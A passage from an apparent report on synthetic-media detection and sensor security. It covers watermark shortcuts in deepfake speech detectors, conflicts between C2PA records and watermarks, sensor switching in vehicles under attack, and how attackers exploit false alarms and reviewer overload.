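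That detector seemed excellent on marked fakes, with an equal error rate of 0.7%. On the same fakes without the mark, it missed 80%, compared with 37% for the detector trained on unmarked speech. When the researchers added the mark to genuine speech, it flagged 58% of the recordings as fake, compared with 0.3%. Training on marked and unmarked copies of both genuine and fake speech fixed this, because the mark no longer predicted whether speech was fake. After that, marking genuine speech changed the false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

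### When a signature and a watermark disagree

A provenance system can combine a signed C2PA record with a watermark, which stays in the pixels if a platform removes the record. Recompressing a picture breaks the exact match between record and file, but the watermark usually survives and can link the picture to its record.

Software generally checks the two separately. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, sort the possible results as follows:

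| | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signed record | Consistent if the record declares AI generation, contradictory if it doesn't | Only the record gives evidence of origin |
| No valid record | Only the watermark gives evidence of origin | No evidence of origin |

The contradiction can arise even when the cryptography is intact, because C2PA doesn't require signers to declare that AI generated a picture. A generated picture may have a valid record that mentions only editing, while the watermark in its pixels identifies it as machine-made. Nemecek and colleagues knew of no system in use that compared the two. Their own joint check correctly sorted all 3,500 test files, including compressed and cropped ones. But these files all came from 500 generated pictures, with no genuine photographs, and the check only had to compare two signals that were easy to read.

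If a picture carries an AI watermark but the detector classifies it as real, someone may have disguised an AI-generated picture. But it may also be a genuine photograph whose watermark was forged, or was added by an AI tool that only brightened it. A platform that treated every such contradiction as proof of fakery would help forgers discredit genuine photographs. It would be safer to show users both findings and ask the photographer for the original file.

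### Choosing a response

After an alarm, a system can stop, switch to other sensors, continue in a limited way, or ask a person to decide. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, A the harm that a response prevents in a real attack, and F the harm that it causes after a false alarm. The response is worthwhile if

qA > (1 − q)F.

Because attacks are rare, q, the share of alarms that are real, is often small even for an accurate test. If only one alarm in a thousand is real, a response is justified only if it prevents about a thousand times as much harm in a real attack as it causes in a false alarm. An emergency stop on a motorway would seldom meet that condition, but a slight reduction in speed might.

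Switching sensors lets a vehicle continue its task after an alarm. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2019) studies a vehicle with one set of accurate sensors that an attacker can reach and a less accurate set that the attacker can't. The vehicle uses the accurate set until dynamic watermarking raises an alarm. Repeated switching can make steering unstable even if each set works well alone, so the vehicle must stay on the less accurate set for a minimum time.

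The researchers simulated a car keeping its lane at 10 metres per second, with backup sensors whose errors could be twice as large as those of the main sensors. They attacked the main sensors with random errors and with a replay. In both cases, the car switched to the backup sensors before drifting far, and then stayed in its lane with slightly worse control.

The simulation doesn't fully support the theory behind it. Hespanhol and colleagues proved that their tests would raise only a finite number of false alarms, however long the drive lasted. But the thresholds the proof covers were too high for quick detection, so in the simulation they used thresholds about one seventh of the lowest it covers. When they tried a range of thresholds, many drives without an attack also included a switch, often in the first four steps. They suggest ignoring those steps.

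A more basic problem is the assumption that nobody can attack the backup. In the simulation, the backup represents satellite navigation, which attackers can spoof. An attacker who knew the switching rule could trigger an alarm to make the car rely on the sensor that is easier to spoof. Khan, Islam and Hasan similarly note that the software that resolves conflicts between sensors can itself become a point of failure.

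A system that limits its operation after an alarm doesn't have to decide which sensor is giving false readings. A car, for example, can slow down and leave a larger gap while it collects more readings. Halving its speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter, which helps whether the alarm is true or false. A newsroom can usually wait for human review, but review usually takes too long for a moving car. If a person takes five seconds to look at a picture, a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 50 metres in that time.

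### Attackers who want a false alarm

An attacker may want to trigger a false alarm, either to stop the system or to discredit genuine evidence. Müller and Debus found that a commercial speech detector was vulnerable to this. It wrongly flagged 4 of 100 genuine English recordings, and 13 after the researchers added a watermark called PerTh, though a hundred recordings are too few to measure the increase precisely. The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data had included a lot of fake speech with this watermark. Removing the watermark from fake speech didn't help it escape detection, so the weakness would mainly help someone who wanted people to dismiss a real recording.

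Attackers can also overwhelm the people who review alarms. Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day and its detector flags 1% of them. At one minute each, reviewing those 100,000 files takes about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time reviewers. An attacker who uploads another 100,000 harmless files designed to trigger the detector doubles the workload. The platform may then raise the detector's threshold or approve files without checking them properly, which makes a later attack easier.

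An ordinary false-alarm rate doesn't measure the risk that an attacker will deliberately trigger false alarms, because it counts errors on inputs that nobody has tried to make suspicious. A sound evaluation should also measure how often an adaptive attacker can get a genuine input flagged. Designers can limit the damage by requiring stronger evidence for more disruptive responses and by making responses easy to reverse.

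In a car, ignoring an alarm and reacting to it can both be dangerous within seconds. The safest response is usually to slow down gently, then pull over somewhere safe if the problem continues. If cars stopped immediately at every alarm, anyone with a suitable light or transmitter could block a road by triggering one.

An identity check can normally refuse access, because a bank customer can wait or prove who they are another way. But if three failed face checks lock the whole account, anyone who can start a check can shut the customer out. The bank can reduce this risk by blocking only the face check and letting the customer use a passport at a branch.

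A media platform can cause harm by leaving a fake online or by removing something genuine. While a person reviews a file, the platform can add a cautious label or limit how widely the file spreads, and it can give the uploader a way to appeal. But an attacker who wants to suppress a genuine video the day before an election may only need to delay it, so the platform should review such urgent cases first.
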